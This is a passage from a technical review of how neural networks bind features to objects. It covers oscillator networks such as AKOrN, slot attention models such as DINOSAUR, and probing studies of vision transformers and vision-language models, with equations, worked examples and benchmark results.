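ẋᵢ = Ωᵢxᵢ + Proj(cᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ), where Proj(y) = y − (y·xᵢ)xᵢ

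The matrix Ωᵢ rotates the vector xᵢ and serves as its natural frequency. The input term cᵢ comes from the image or the previous layer and acts like a fixed oscillator that pulls on xᵢ. The couplings Jᵢⱼ are now matrices, which can turn a neighbour's vector before it pulls on xᵢ.

The projection removes the part of the pull that points along xᵢ, which could only change the vector's length. If xᵢ is (1, 0) and the total pull is (0.6, 0.8), the projection leaves (0, 0.8). The pull was at 53° to xᵢ, and 0.8 is the sine of 53°, so with N = 2 and plain numbers as couplings, the update follows Kuramoto's original rule. The network then takes a small step along the projected pull and rescales the vector to length 1. A step of half the projected pull gives (1, 0.4), which rescales to (0.93, 0.37), a turn of 22°. A layer typically repeats this update 4 to 16 times with the same weights.

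The couplings can come from a convolution, which connects neighbouring positions with fixed weights, or from attention, which computes the weights from the current state of the oscillators. Attention lets the couplings differ from scene to scene, which is necessary for the coloured shapes.

After the last update, a readout takes weighted sums of the oscillators and passes on only the lengths of the resulting vectors. The sum of two unit vectors has length 2 if they are aligned and 0 if they are opposite, whatever direction the pair points in. The squared length of x₁ + x₂ is 2 + 2(x₁·x₂), so the readout in effect multiplies the oscillators together, which a linear probe on phases cannot do.

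### Finding objects

To test whether AKOrN separates objects, Miyato and colleagues trained it, without any information about objects, to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. They then clustered its output features and compared the clusters with the true objects. Their main control, iterated self-attention, also applies one attention layer repeatedly, but without the Kuramoto update. The adjusted Rand scores below include results on CLEVRTex, a version of CLEVR with textured objects and backgrounds.

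| Model | Tetrominoes | dSprites | CLEVR | CLEVRTex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated self-attention | 0.858 | 0.681 | 0.825 | 0.763 |
| AKOrN | 0.886 | 0.783 | 0.910 | 0.805 |
| AKOrN, finer feature map | 0.931 | 0.871 | 0.946 | 0.877 |
| Slot attention | 0.995 | 0.913 | 0.988 | 0.624 |

The finer map comes from running the network on slightly shifted copies of the image and interleaving the outputs. AKOrN was the first network without object slots to compete with slot-based methods on CLEVRTex, although the best slot-based method scored 0.929. AKOrN did much worse with convolutional couplings, scoring 0.590 on CLEVR.

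To test AKOrN on photographs, Miyato and colleagues trained it on ImageNet and measured how well its clusters overlapped with real objects. The average overlap on Pascal VOC was 0.520, against 0.472 for DINO and 0.407 for Rotating Features. On COCO, a harder set of photographs, AKOrN scored 0.313, below the 0.350 of the best slot-based method. They did not report results for iterated self-attention on photographs, so we can't tell from these scores how much the oscillators contributed.

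### Sudoku

Miyato and colleagues also trained AKOrN to fill in Sudoku boards with 31 to 42 given digits, then tested it on similar boards and on harder ones with 17 to 34. A board counted as solved only if every cell was right. With the same 16 updates as in training, AKOrN solved 99.8 percent of the similar boards and 16.6 percent of the harder ones. Iterated self-attention did about as well, solving 99.7 and 14.1 percent.

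A gap in accuracy appeared when the trained networks ran for longer. AKOrN solved 51.7 percent of the harder boards with 128 updates. Iterated self-attention solved 34.4 percent with 32 updates, and its accuracy on the similar boards fell to 95.7 percent.

The rest of AKOrN's advantage came from choosing among several attempts. The method uses a quantity called the energy, which is low when the oscillators agree with their couplings and inputs:

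E = −½ Σᵢⱼ xᵢ·Jᵢⱼxⱼ − Σᵢ cᵢ·xᵢ

Blank cells start with random vectors, so different runs can give different answers to the same board. Keeping the answer from the run with the lowest total energy raised accuracy on the harder boards to 81.6 percent with 100 runs and to 89.5 percent with a thousand or more. The best earlier method in the comparison solved 62.1 percent.

### Robustness

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly to make a network misclassify it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such attacks reduced the accuracy of a standard network and an iterated convolutional network to zero. A convolutional AKOrN still classified 58.9 percent of the attacked images correctly, although Miyato and colleagues had not trained it on such images. The best network trained on attacked images classified 73.7 percent correctly. On corrupted images, AKOrN's confidence differed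 from its accuracy by an average of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for the standard network.

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, found the same effect. Random starting states can make attacks fail without making a network more robust, so they averaged the attack over 20 random starts. AKOrN still kept 65.0 percent accuracy, and 76.6 percent after an additional stage of pretraining. But both groups found this robustness only with N = 2. In Miyato and colleagues' tests with N = 4, which works for objects and Sudoku, the accuracy of a version of AKOrN with attention in its last layer fell to zero under attack. In any case, robustness on CIFAR-10 is not evidence of binding, because its pictures mostly show one object.

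### Separating activity from timing

Every oscillator in AKOrN has length 1, so AKOrN can't use a zero magnitude to represent that a feature is absent. *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons* (Fanaskov and Oseledets, 2025) also criticises AKOrN as an effective but theoretically incoherent mixture of Kuramoto updates and standard layers. It proposes splitting each neuron into a threshold unit xᵢ, which is an ordinary artificial neuron that represents average activity, and an oscillator μᵢ, which represents timing.

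They connect the two parts in what they call the Hopfield-Kuramoto model, after the Hopfield network, an older model of memory. In one version, with g as the activation function of the threshold units, the equations are:

- ẋᵢ = Σⱼ (μᵢ·μⱼ) Wᵢⱼ g(xⱼ) − xᵢ + bᵢ
- μ̇ᵢ = Ωμᵢ + Proj(Σⱼ g(xᵢ) g(xⱼ) Wᵢⱼ μⱼ)

The alignment of two oscillators scales the connection between their threshold units, just as phase alignment scales the messages between SyncNet's modules. In turn, two oscillators affect each other only if both threshold units are active, so absent features don't affect the grouping.

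This version has an energy that never increases:

E = Σᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ) g(xᵢ) − L(x) − ½ Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ g(xᵢ) g(xⱼ) (μᵢ·μⱼ)

Here L is a function whose slope with respect to xᵢ is g(xᵢ). The last term lowers the energy when active neurons with a positive connection align. The network's energy decreases as it moves towards a stable state, as in a Hopfield network recalling a stored pattern from a partial cue.

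The proof requires symmetric connections (Wᵢⱼ = Wⱼᵢ), an activation function that never decreases, and the same rotation Ω for every oscillator. With a shared rotation, all the vectors turn together, and their relative directions change as if there were no rotation. AKOrN has neither symmetric connections nor a shared rotation. When Miyato and colleagues forced its connections to be symmetric, it solved only 1.4 percent of the harder Sudoku boards, compared with 16.6 percent for the normal version at the same number of updates. The energy function therefore describes the Hopfield-Kuramoto model well but doesn't explain why AKOrN works.

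Fanaskov and Oseledets tested a related version in which alignment adds to the connection weights instead of multiplying them. They trained threshold units to recognise handwritten digits with 97.2 percent accuracy, froze them, and swapped the labels for 0 and 1, which reduced accuracy to 76.3 percent. Training only the oscillators and the strength of their influence restored accuracy to 97.0 percent. In a harder variant, the oscillators received a second digit that indicated whether to swap, and the best accuracy was 93.6 percent. So oscillators can switch one set of neurons between two computations, but this experiment doesn't involve several objects or test binding.

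### Synchrony, iteration or normalisation

Much of AKOrN's success at finding objects comes from iteration. On CLEVRTex, an ordinary eight-layer vision transformer scored 0.464, a single self-attention layer applied repeatedly scored 0.657, and a one-layer AKOrN scored 0.756. About two thirds of the improvement was therefore achieved without the Kuramoto update.

Rescaling the vectors to length 1 explains much of the remainder. With both the rescaling and the projection removed, a two-layer AKOrN's score fell from 0.805 to 0.662. Removing only the projection lowered it to 0.790, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. The projection mattered more in other tests, where removing it lowered accuracy on the harder Sudoku boards from 51.7 to 45.0 percent and accuracy under attack from 64.9 to 0.1 percent.

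The rotation term, the only part that makes a lone oscillator oscillate, contributed little to a single run, and AKOrN still solved 49.6 percent of the harder boards without it. Rotation mattered more when choosing among 100 runs by their final energy. AKOrN then solved 74.0 percent of the boards with rotation and 46.8 percent without it, because low energy no longer indicated a correct answer once rotation was removed. The version closest to Kuramoto's original model, with N = 2, scored 0.446 on CLEVRTex and solved almost no Sudoku boards.

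The couplings aren't specific to oscillators either. *Selective Synchronization Attention* (2026) points out that AKOrN still uses standard attention to pass information between tokens, and proposes replacing that attention with a synchronisation rule. Miyato and colleagues cite a mathematical result that repeated self-attention with normalisation makes tokens cluster.

Later work on Sudoku also favours the simpler explanation. Kamiya, Koyama and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback*, had difficulty training the original AKOrN on Sudoku-Extreme, a harder set of puzzles. They put a transformer block inside the update, dropped the rotation term, and kept the unit vectors and the projection. They compared this version with two iterated networks without oscillators, ItrSA++ and TRM, and gave all three an extra force that pushes apart the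 vectors of cells with different predicted digits. The modified AKOrN solved 91.5 percent of the Sudoku puzzles, ItrSA++ 77.0 percent and TRM 74.2 percent. On mazes the order was reversed, with TRM solving 92.8 percent, ItrSA++ 85.3 percent and the modified AKOrN 78.8 percent. A looped transformer in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) has since solved 97.9 percent of Sudoku-Extreme, so iteration without oscillators is enough for this task. The Kuramoto update still has an advantage over iterated attention for object discovery, but most of it seems to come from keeping small groups of numbers at unit length.

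### What the aligned vectors have in common

Kamiya and colleagues also found that midway through a puzzle, the vectors of nearly all the blank cells point the same way. Once AKOrN has found the solution, they split into one cluster per digit, so all the cells that contain a 7 are aligned. The cell is the entity and the digit is its attribute, so alignment marks a shared attribute rather than a shared entity. A researcher who assumed that aligned vectors belong to one object would misread this network.

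The separation between clusters affects the answers. The extra force raised AKOrN's accuracy by 7.6 points in one test. It was less effective without the component that separates cells with different digits, even after adjusting for the force's strength. On Sudoku, a force that pushed all the blank cells apart worked equally well.

No comparable test exists for objects in images. Miyato and colleagues clustered the features that the readout produces, but those features could distinguish objects even if the oscillators' directions did not label them. To test binding, one could swap the directions of the oscillators that respond to red and to blue, leave the shape oscillators unchanged, and check whether the network now treats the red square as a blue one.

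## Slot attention: a separate vector for each object

Phase codes keep one shared set of features and label each feature with its object. Slot attention instead gives each object its own vector, called a slot. If the red square and the blue circle have separate vectors, the network doesn't need to add their codes, so it avoids the superposition catastrophe. It is hard to get each object's features into the right vector without labels that show where the objects are.

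### The algorithm

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, start from a set of feature vectors, one for each position in an image. The algorithm turns them into a smaller set of slots:

1. Draw each initial slot at random from a normal distribution. Training sets the distribution's mean and spread, which all the slots share.
2. Apply learned linear maps. Each feature i gets a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and each slot j gets a query qⱼ. Keys and queries determine what goes where, and values are the content that the slots receive.
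3. Score each feature against each slot: Mᵢⱼ = kᵢ·qⱼ / √D, where D is the length of these vectors.
4. Take a softmax over the slots: aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ). This is the share of feature i that goes to slot j.
5. Give each slot the weighted mean of the values: uⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼvᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢⱼ.
6. Update the slot with a gated recurrent unit, a small network that learns how much of the old slot to keep and how much of uⱼ to add. Another small network can then refine the result.
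7. Repeat from the queries onwards, three times in all during training.

Step 4 is the main difference from ordinary attention because it takes the softmax over the slots instead of the inputs. With a softmax over the inputs, each slot's weights would be normalized independently, so two slots could both attend fully to the red square. With a softmax over the slots, the slots' shares of each feature add up to 1, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. Performance fell sharply when Locatello and colleagues used the softmax over the inputs instead.

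For example, suppose an image has two patches of a red square and one patch of a blue circle, with the codes (1,0 | 1,0) and (0,1 | 0,1) as before, and the linear maps leave all vectors unchanged. The algorithm rescales every slot to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before scoring it. Suppose the random slots after rescaling are A = (1.4, −1.4 | 0, 0) and B = (−1.4, 0 | 0, 1.4). Since D is 4, the algorithm divides the dot products by 2. Each patch of the red square scores 0.7 with A and −0.7 with B, and the softmax turns them into shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The blue circle's scores and shares are the reverse.

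| | Square, patch 1 | Square, patch 2 | Circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Slot B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the weights for the mean. Slot A receives (0.89, 0.11 | 0.89, 0.11) and slot B receives (0.33, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.67). Suppose these vectors replace the old slots. After rescaling they become (1, −1 | 1, −1) and (−1, 1 | −1, 1), and in the next round slot A takes 88 percent of each square patch. Its new content is 94 percent red square, and slot B's is 79 percent blue circle. Slot A still adds features together, but this does little harm because nearly all of them belong to one object.

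Without its learned parts, this procedure is a soft form of k-means clustering. That version had an adjusted Rand index of 0.755 on CLEVR images with up to six objects, compared with 0.988 for the full algorithm.

The algorithm doesn't define what an object is, so the slots could divide the image by colour or region instead unless the training task favours objects. In the unsupervised version, a decoder produces a picture and a mask from each slot separately, then uses the masks to blend the pictures into one image. Training minimises the difference between this image and the original.

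### Finding the slot that holds an object

The slots are interchangeable because their starting values are all drawn from the same distribution and they all go through the same maps. Locatello and colleagues prove that reordering the initial slots reorders the final ones in the same way and changes nothing else. If A and B had swapped starting values in the example, the red square would have ended up in B.

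This makes an object's attributes easy to read together. If a probe for "red" and a probe for "square" are both positive on the same slot, the slot holds a red square. The same two probes work on every slot. But a researcher still has to find out which object in the image the slot holds, and the slot's number doesn't identify it, since the red square may be in slot 2 on one run and slot 5 on the next.

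Slots can be matched to objects by location or by content. *Slot State Space Models* (2024) matches them by location, comparing the slots' masks with the objects' true outlines before training probes on the slots. Locatello and colleagues matched them by content. They had a classifier predict an object's properties from each slot, then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of slots and real objects with the lowest total error. Because this pairing requires the objects' true properties, a high score shows that the right attributes occur together in some slot, but not that someone without labels could find that slot.

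Dedhia and Jha (2024), in *Neural Slot Interpreters*, criticize one-to-one matching for assuming that each slot holds one object. Their method learns a space in which each object's description goes to the nearest slot, so several descriptions can share a slot. In one photograph, several bowls and a spoon went to the same slot. This describes a slot's contents more realistically, but if a slot holds both a bowl and a spoon, we can no longer tell which is silver by finding "silver" in the slot.

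A researcher who knows where an object is can choose the slot whose mask is centred closest to it. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023) do this to edit single objects in *Leveraging Image Augmentation for Object Manipulation*. They trained a network to shift, resize and recolour whole images by adding a learned vector to every slot. When they then edited just one slot, only its object changed, so the decoder uses the information in that slot for that object. This result was likely because the decoder draws each slot separately.

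### The original results

Slot attention matched or beat the best unsupervised methods of 2020 on simple synthetic scenes. On flat coloured sprites it scored 0.913, against 0.767 for IODINE, an earlier method that repeatedly decodes the image and corrects its guesses. The two tied on CLEVR, but slot attention trained in about a day and IODINE in about a week on similar hardware. Slot attention did not depend on colour on CLEVR, where it scored 0.985 with grayscale images, but it scored only 0.694 on white sprites against a black background. In one of the five training runs on Tetrominoes, it divided the images into stripes, and Locatello and colleagues left that run out of the average.

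The property prediction task tested binding more directly, because a prediction counted as correct only if the shape, material, colour and size all matched the same object. Slot attention reached an average precision of 94.3 percent, compared with 85.2 percent for the best earlier method. An ordinary network that wrote its output into a fixed, ordered list of vectors reached only 19.8 percent, so having separate vectors is not enough. Slot attention's precision fell to 56.0 percent when the predicted position also had to be within 0.5 units of the true one, on axes running from −3 to 3.

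### From synthetic scenes to photographs

On photographs, the original method produces regular patterns that have little to do with objects. Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* that reconstructing pixels rewards a network for getting colours right, which separates objects only if each has a distinctive colour. Their model, DINOSAUR, instead reconstructs the features of the pretrained vision model DINO. These features vary much less within an object than pixels do.

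The improvement came from changing the reconstruction target. When Seitzer and colleagues encoded the image with DINO but still trained the network to reconstruct pixels, the masks came out as stripes. With DINO features as the target, an encoder trained from scratch did about as well as a pretrained one.

DINOSAUR was the first unsupervised slot model to work on unrestricted photographs, but what it groups depends on the decoder. On Pascal VOC, masks from a transformer decoder had an average best overlap of 0.440 with individual objects and 0.512 with whole classes. A simpler decoder that handled each slot separately scored 0.395 and 0.409. The transformer decoder tends to put related objects, such as two dogs, into one slot. If one dog is brown and the other is asleep, the slot's vector mixes their attributes, so the problem of binding each attribute to the right dog remains.

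### Split objects, merged objects and lost identities

The number of slots is usually fixed in advance. DINOSAUR used seven on COCO, where a photograph may contain two objects or dozens. Objects have to share slots when there are too few, and one object may be split across several when there are too many. In *When Slots Compete*, Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026) reduce this splitting by merging slots during training when their attention maps overlap enough. This improved segmentation in DINOSAUR and two later models.

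A split object can mislead a probe, because an attribute missing from one slot may be in another. In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) tested whether a language model that answers questions about photographs relies on the right slots. For each answer, they selected the slots where a small change affected the answer most. A correct answer earned a score equal to the overlap between those slots' masks and the objects the question was about. With slots from DINOSAURv2, a version of DINOSAUR built on the newer DINOv2, the model answered 66.3 percent of questions correctly but scored only 11.9 out of 100. Inaccurate masks explain part of the gap, since the score was only 32.4 even when the researchers ignored which slots had influenced the answer. The rest suggests that answers often depend on slots other than the one that covers the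 object, although sensitivity to small changes is a rough measure of how much the model uses a slot.

In video, a slot also has to follow its object from frame to frame. Most methods carry the slots over from one frame to the next, but a slot can switch to a different object during fast motion or when one object hides another. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. First, the same vector has to represent both an object's changing appearance, which is needed to reconstruct each frame, and its stable identity. Second, step 5 takes a weighted mean. If an object disappears behind another, its slot may get only 5 percent of every feature, but dividing by the total turns these small shares into a full-sized average of the other objects.

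Tran and colleagues gave each slot one vector for appearance and another for identity. They also multiplied each weight in the mean by the square root of the slot's original share, so a slot with 5 percent of every feature receives an update only 22 percent as large as it would otherwise be. Their model raised the adjusted Rand index by 0.037 on MOVi-D, a set of synthetic videos, and by 0.097 on the real videos of YouTube-VIS. If slots don't track objects reliably, a researcher who identifies a slot's object in one frame must check it again in later frames.

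### Whether slots still help

Pretrained segmentation models have weakened the case for using slots to find objects. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared slot models with SAM and HQES, two segmenters trained on images with object masks. On MOVi-E, which has 11 to 23 realistic objects in each scene, SAM had an average best overlap of 0.697 and HQES 0.638. The best slot model, FT-DINOSAUR, reached 0.299, even though it was trained on MOVi-E and the segmenters were not. Segmenters can also handle any number of objects. Cutting out each object and encoding it separately gives one vector per object without slot attention. However, Rubinstein and colleagues found that choosing the relevant mask remains hard, so this approach also does not settle which vector to read.

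Researchers disagree more about whether slots help a network reason. Vision models such as DINOv2 produce a vector for each patch of an image, and slot attention compresses these into a handful. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues make the best case for this compression in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026). They trained small transformers to answer questions about synthetic scenes, giving them either 256 DINOv2 patch vectors or seven DINOSAURv2 slots. Every object in the test scenes had a combination of properties absent from training, such as a blue cube when the training scenes had included only red cubes and blue spheres.

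With a two-layer transformer, slots improved accuracy on CLEVRTex by 7.0, 12.3 and 5.6 percentage points, in order from the most to the least varied training scenes. On the other two sets of scenes, the difference was between −0.3 and +1.6 points. With five layers, most of the advantage disappeared, and slots were 2.9 points worse on CLEVRTex after the most varied training and 0.1 points better after the least varied. Simpler ways of compressing the patches into seven vectors did worse than slots in nearly every test, so the shorter input doesn't fully explain the benefit. The results suggest that patches contain much of the same information about objects as slots, but that a small network can extract it more easily from slots.

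Singh and colleagues tested slots on photographs by giving them as input to language models of about 3 and 7 billion parameters. On questions that only required detecting whether an object was present, seven DINOSAURv2 slots did almost as well as 196 DINOv2 patches, with the smaller model answering 81.8 percent correctly from slots and 82.0 percent from patches. Slots did worse on SugarCrepe, which depends more on binding because the model must reject captions that, for example, swap two objects' attributes. There the smaller model scored 76.0 percent with slots and 82.1 percent with patches. The gap was wider for the larger model, which scored 78.2 percent with slots and 88.1 percent with patches.

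In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) found that patches did better than slots with almost every language model and test they tried. For the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna, accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, was 63.1 percent with DINOv2 patches and at most 56.8 percent with slots. When they raised the number of slots in FT-DINOSAUR from 7 to 64 or 144, slots still scored lower than patches on their general tests.

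To find out why, they kept each slot's mask but replaced its vector with the plain average of the DINOv2 patches inside the mask. The table shows Vicuna's scores on two tests of visual understanding, MME (out of 2,000) and CV-Bench (percent). The last column shows how often a linear probe identified an object's category.

| Masks | Vector for each mask | MME | CV-Bench | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
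| DINOSAURv2 | Slot | 1,510 | 56.5 | 62.8% |
| DINOSAURv2 | Patch average | 1,537 | 56.2 | 62.8% |
| FT-DINOSAUR | Slot | 1,436 | 55.5 | 49.1% |
| FT-DINOSAUR | Patch average | 1,614 | 58.5 | 61.2% |
| None | All patches | 1,661 | 59.2 | – |

Dey and colleagues conclude that encoding objects into slots inherently loses information. Their results support this for FT-DINOSAUR, but using patch averages instead made almost no difference for DINOSAURv2, so the size of the loss depends on the model. The patch averages also did better with FT-DINOSAUR's more accurate masks than with DINOSAURv2's on MME and CV-Bench, though not in predicting categories. Dividing a scene into objects can therefore help even if encoding those objects as slot vectors doesn't.

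Kapl and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic scenes, while Dey and colleagues used pretrained language models and photographs. Kapl and colleagues found that the benefit of slots shrank when they made the transformer larger, and Dey and colleagues found that larger language models gained more from patches than from slots. Slots seem most useful when data or computing power is scarce.

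Representing an image as patches has problems too. When Dey and colleagues blacked out everything in a photograph that a question did not mention, the vision-language model Qwen-2.5-VL improved from 78.7 to 81.9 percent accuracy on questions about whether an object was present. Accuracy reached 81.5 percent when they instead encoded the original photograph and replaced only the background vectors with those from the blacked-out version. Since the object's vectors came from the original image, most of the interference must arise in the language model. The result is better evidence of distraction than of the binding failure they describe, because a model can tell whether a photograph contains a remote control without binding any attribute to it.

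## Vision transformers: binding without a built-in mechanism

A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of small patches and keeps one vector for each. It has no built-in mechanism, such as phases or object slots, for grouping patches into objects. Patches exchange information only through attention, so a vision transformer that groups them must have learned to do so in training.

### Do two patches belong to the same object?

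Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to predict whether two patches, x and y, belong to the same object, using only the patches' vectors. They used photographs from ADE20K, a collection with labelled objects, and divided each into 1,369 patches.

A linear probe can't do this task. It gives each patch a score, adds the two scores and a constant b, and outputs "same object" if the total is positive. Suppose every patch of a square scores p and every patch of a circle scores q. Two square patches total 2p + b and two circle patches total 2q + b, and both totals must be positive for the probe to be right. But a mixed pair totals p + q + b, which is the average of the other two totals, so it is also positive and the probe wrongly outputs "same object".

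A quadratic probe multiplies the two vectors together to get the score xᵀMy + b, where M is a learned matrix. If part of the vector is (1,0) in every patch of the square and (0,1) in every patch of the circle, the dot product of those parts is 1 for two patches of the same object and 0 for patches of different objects. Setting b to −0.5 then separates the two cases. Reading a phase code also requires a product, for a similar reason. Attention also scores each pair of patches with a product of this form, so the next layer could in principle use the grouping.

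Another approach is to classify each patch separately and then compare the labels. A probe for object classes labels patches from two different cars "car", so they are wrongly counted as the same object. A probe for individual objects has to assign each one a number, but the numbering is arbitrary in a new photograph. From the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onwards, both kinds of probe did worse than the quadratic probe.

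The table shows the quadratic probe's best accuracy on each model. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always predicting "different" would be 72.6 percent accurate. Depth runs from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last.

| Model | What it learned from | Best accuracy | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | Altered views of the same image | 86.7% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | Same | 87.5% | 0.82 |
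| DINOv2-Large | Same | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | Same | 88.8% | 0.77 |
| Supervised ViT-L | Class labels | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | Captions | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3% | 0.13 |

On DINOv2-Large, the probe avoids 64 percent of the errors that always answering "different" would produce, but on MAE it avoids only 14 percent. This gap suggests that the probe did not learn to group patches by itself from the training labels, because it should then have done about equally well on MAE, which has a similar architecture. What a transformer learns about objects therefore seems to depend on its training objective.

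### Similar appearance or the same object

Patches of one object often look alike, so the probe might only measure similarity. A cut-off on the distance between the two vectors scored 77.2 percent. Cosine similarity, the plain dot product and the next layer's own attention weights also did worse than the quadratic probe. But these were weak baselines, because Li and colleagues fitted only one constant for each and a matrix for the quadratic probe.

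A harder test used an image of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe matched patches with similar surfaces. By the middle layers, it largely grouped the patches of each car. Towards the final layers, it increasingly treated all the red cars as one object. A researcher who probed only the last layer could conclude that the model had never distinguished the cars.

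The model must use location to tell identical cars apart. Li and colleagues prove that attention gives the same output for two patches with the same content and the same position code. They also found that a patch's coordinates became harder to decode at layer 21, late in the network, which is consistent with the model no longer distinguishing the cars.

They then took four copies of one car and subtracted the first copy's vectors from those of the other three, patch by patch. The differences formed three separate clusters, one for each remaining copy, in just three dimensions. They interpret this as a compact label for each object, but each copy also had its own location, so the clusters could reflect location instead. A photograph of overlapping deer is more persuasive, though it is only one example. In it, the probe told the deer apart and matched disconnected parts of the same deer.

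To test whether the network uses the signal, Li and colleagues shuffled the component that the probe reads among the patches of an image at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. They then retrained a simple segmenter on the result. Its average overlap with individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2 percent, and with object classes from 44.1 to 39.2 percent. The model's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead gave every patch the average component of its true object, overlap with individual objects rose to 37.0 percent.

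These results suggest that the signal is useful, but the experiment compared the shuffled network only with the intact one. Shuffling any other component of the same size might do similar damage. Attention weights in the middle layers also correlated only modestly with the probe's scores, at 0.16 and 0.20. Li and colleagues say they have not shown that binding causes better performance on later tasks.

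This test covers only part of the binding problem. It measures whether a model identifies which patches belong together, which Greff and colleagues call segregation. A model that answers questions about a picture must also attach "red" to the square when it describes the scene.

### Binding errors in the models of 2024

A vision-language model passes the patch vectors from a vision transformer to a language model, which answers questions about the image. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on three tasks taken from or inspired by research on human vision. All four models are now several generations old.

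In the visual search task, the models had to determine whether a target was present among 4 to 50 other objects. They were always right when the target had a unique colour, such as one green circle among red ones. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so that only its combination of colour and shape was unique, they were right about 90 percent of the time with five objects and much less often with more.

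The models counted accurately up to about five objects and much less accurately from six onwards. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between objects that share features. But the errors with identical objects are better explained as failures to keep the objects separate. They can't come from giving a colour to the wrong shape, because swapping the colours of two identical objects changes nothing.

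The scene description task tested attribute binding more directly. The models had to list the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. Campbell and colleagues counted "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A red square, a red circle and a blue circle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a blue square. Models made more errors in scenes with more triplets.

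Separating the objects improved GPT-4V's accuracy. In a further task with several pairs of shapes, it listed all the features correctly 85 percent of the time when the pairs shared one image and 100 percent when each pair had its own image.

Campbell and colleagues take these binding errors as evidence that the model builds its codes from reusable parts, which also help it handle new combinations of features. If it had a dedicated code for every combination, objects that share a feature would not interfere with each other.

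### Spatial indices

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, gets the binding right. They showed it an image and a caption that described all the objects but one, and had it complete the caption. For an image with a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, the caption might be "This is an image with a red square and a". They found three stages:

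1. At the caption's words for the red square, attention heads in layers 15 to 17 match the description to the image and retrieve the square's location.
2. At the last word, heads in layers 18 to 21 use the locations already described to work out the location of the remaining object, here "right".
3. Heads in layers 21 to 27 attend to the image patches at that location and retrieve the features, here "blue" and "circle".

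The location serves as an index for the object, much like the tags that language models attach to entities in text. Assouel and colleagues call this index a position ID. It is independent of content, because "right" can refer to an object of any colour or shape.

To test the second stage, they ran the model on a second image with the two objects swapped. With the same caption, the remaining object was still the blue circle, but its location was now "left". They copied the output of individual attention heads at the last word from this run into the original run. The answer should stay the same if a head carries "blue", but if it carries "left", later heads should attend to the left of the original image and retrieve "red". The heads that shifted the answer towards "red" were mainly in layers 18 to 21.

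A second intervention changed the index on the image side. Attention finds the right patches by comparing a query from the text with a key from each patch. Assouel and colleagues averaged the difference between the keys at two locations over many images, which should largely cancel out the objects' own features. They then added this difference to the keys of one object and subtracted it from those of the other. When asked for the colour of the first object, the model now gave the colour of the second in 93 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the pair of locations. The swap had to be made in layers 21 to 28 and worked far less well in earlier layers. This is close to an ideal test of binding because the image still contains the same objects and only the index leading to each one has changed.

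The index also explains some of the errors. In one set of images, all nine objects in a 3×3 grid had different colours and shapes. In another, the nine objects were all the combinations of three colours and three shapes, so every feature appeared three times. The vectors encoded location less clearly when objects shared features. Assouel and colleagues repaired the encoding by replacing the last word's vector at layer 18 with an average over trials without shared features in which the missing object was in the same place.

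| Grid | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4×4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The repair recovered about half of the lost accuracy. However, the replacement vector encoded the correct location, which the model would otherwise have had to work out itself. So the result shows that the later heads can often retrieve the right features when they receive a clear index, but it doesn't explain why the original index was unclear. Either the rest of the loss has a different source, or the average was an imperfect substitute.

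A researcher can use this mechanism to read the binding. At an image patch, the location identifies the object, so a probe that detects "red" there also shows which object is red. At the last word, the vector mostly encodes the object's location in the middle layers and its features in later layers. A probe at a single layer may therefore detect "blue" without showing which object is blue, and the researcher would have to combine it with a probe for location a few layers earlier. Assouel and colleagues tested only one model, on neat grids of coloured shapes where each location holds one object. Overlapping objects would be harder to identify by location.

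### Interference, and pointing as a remedy

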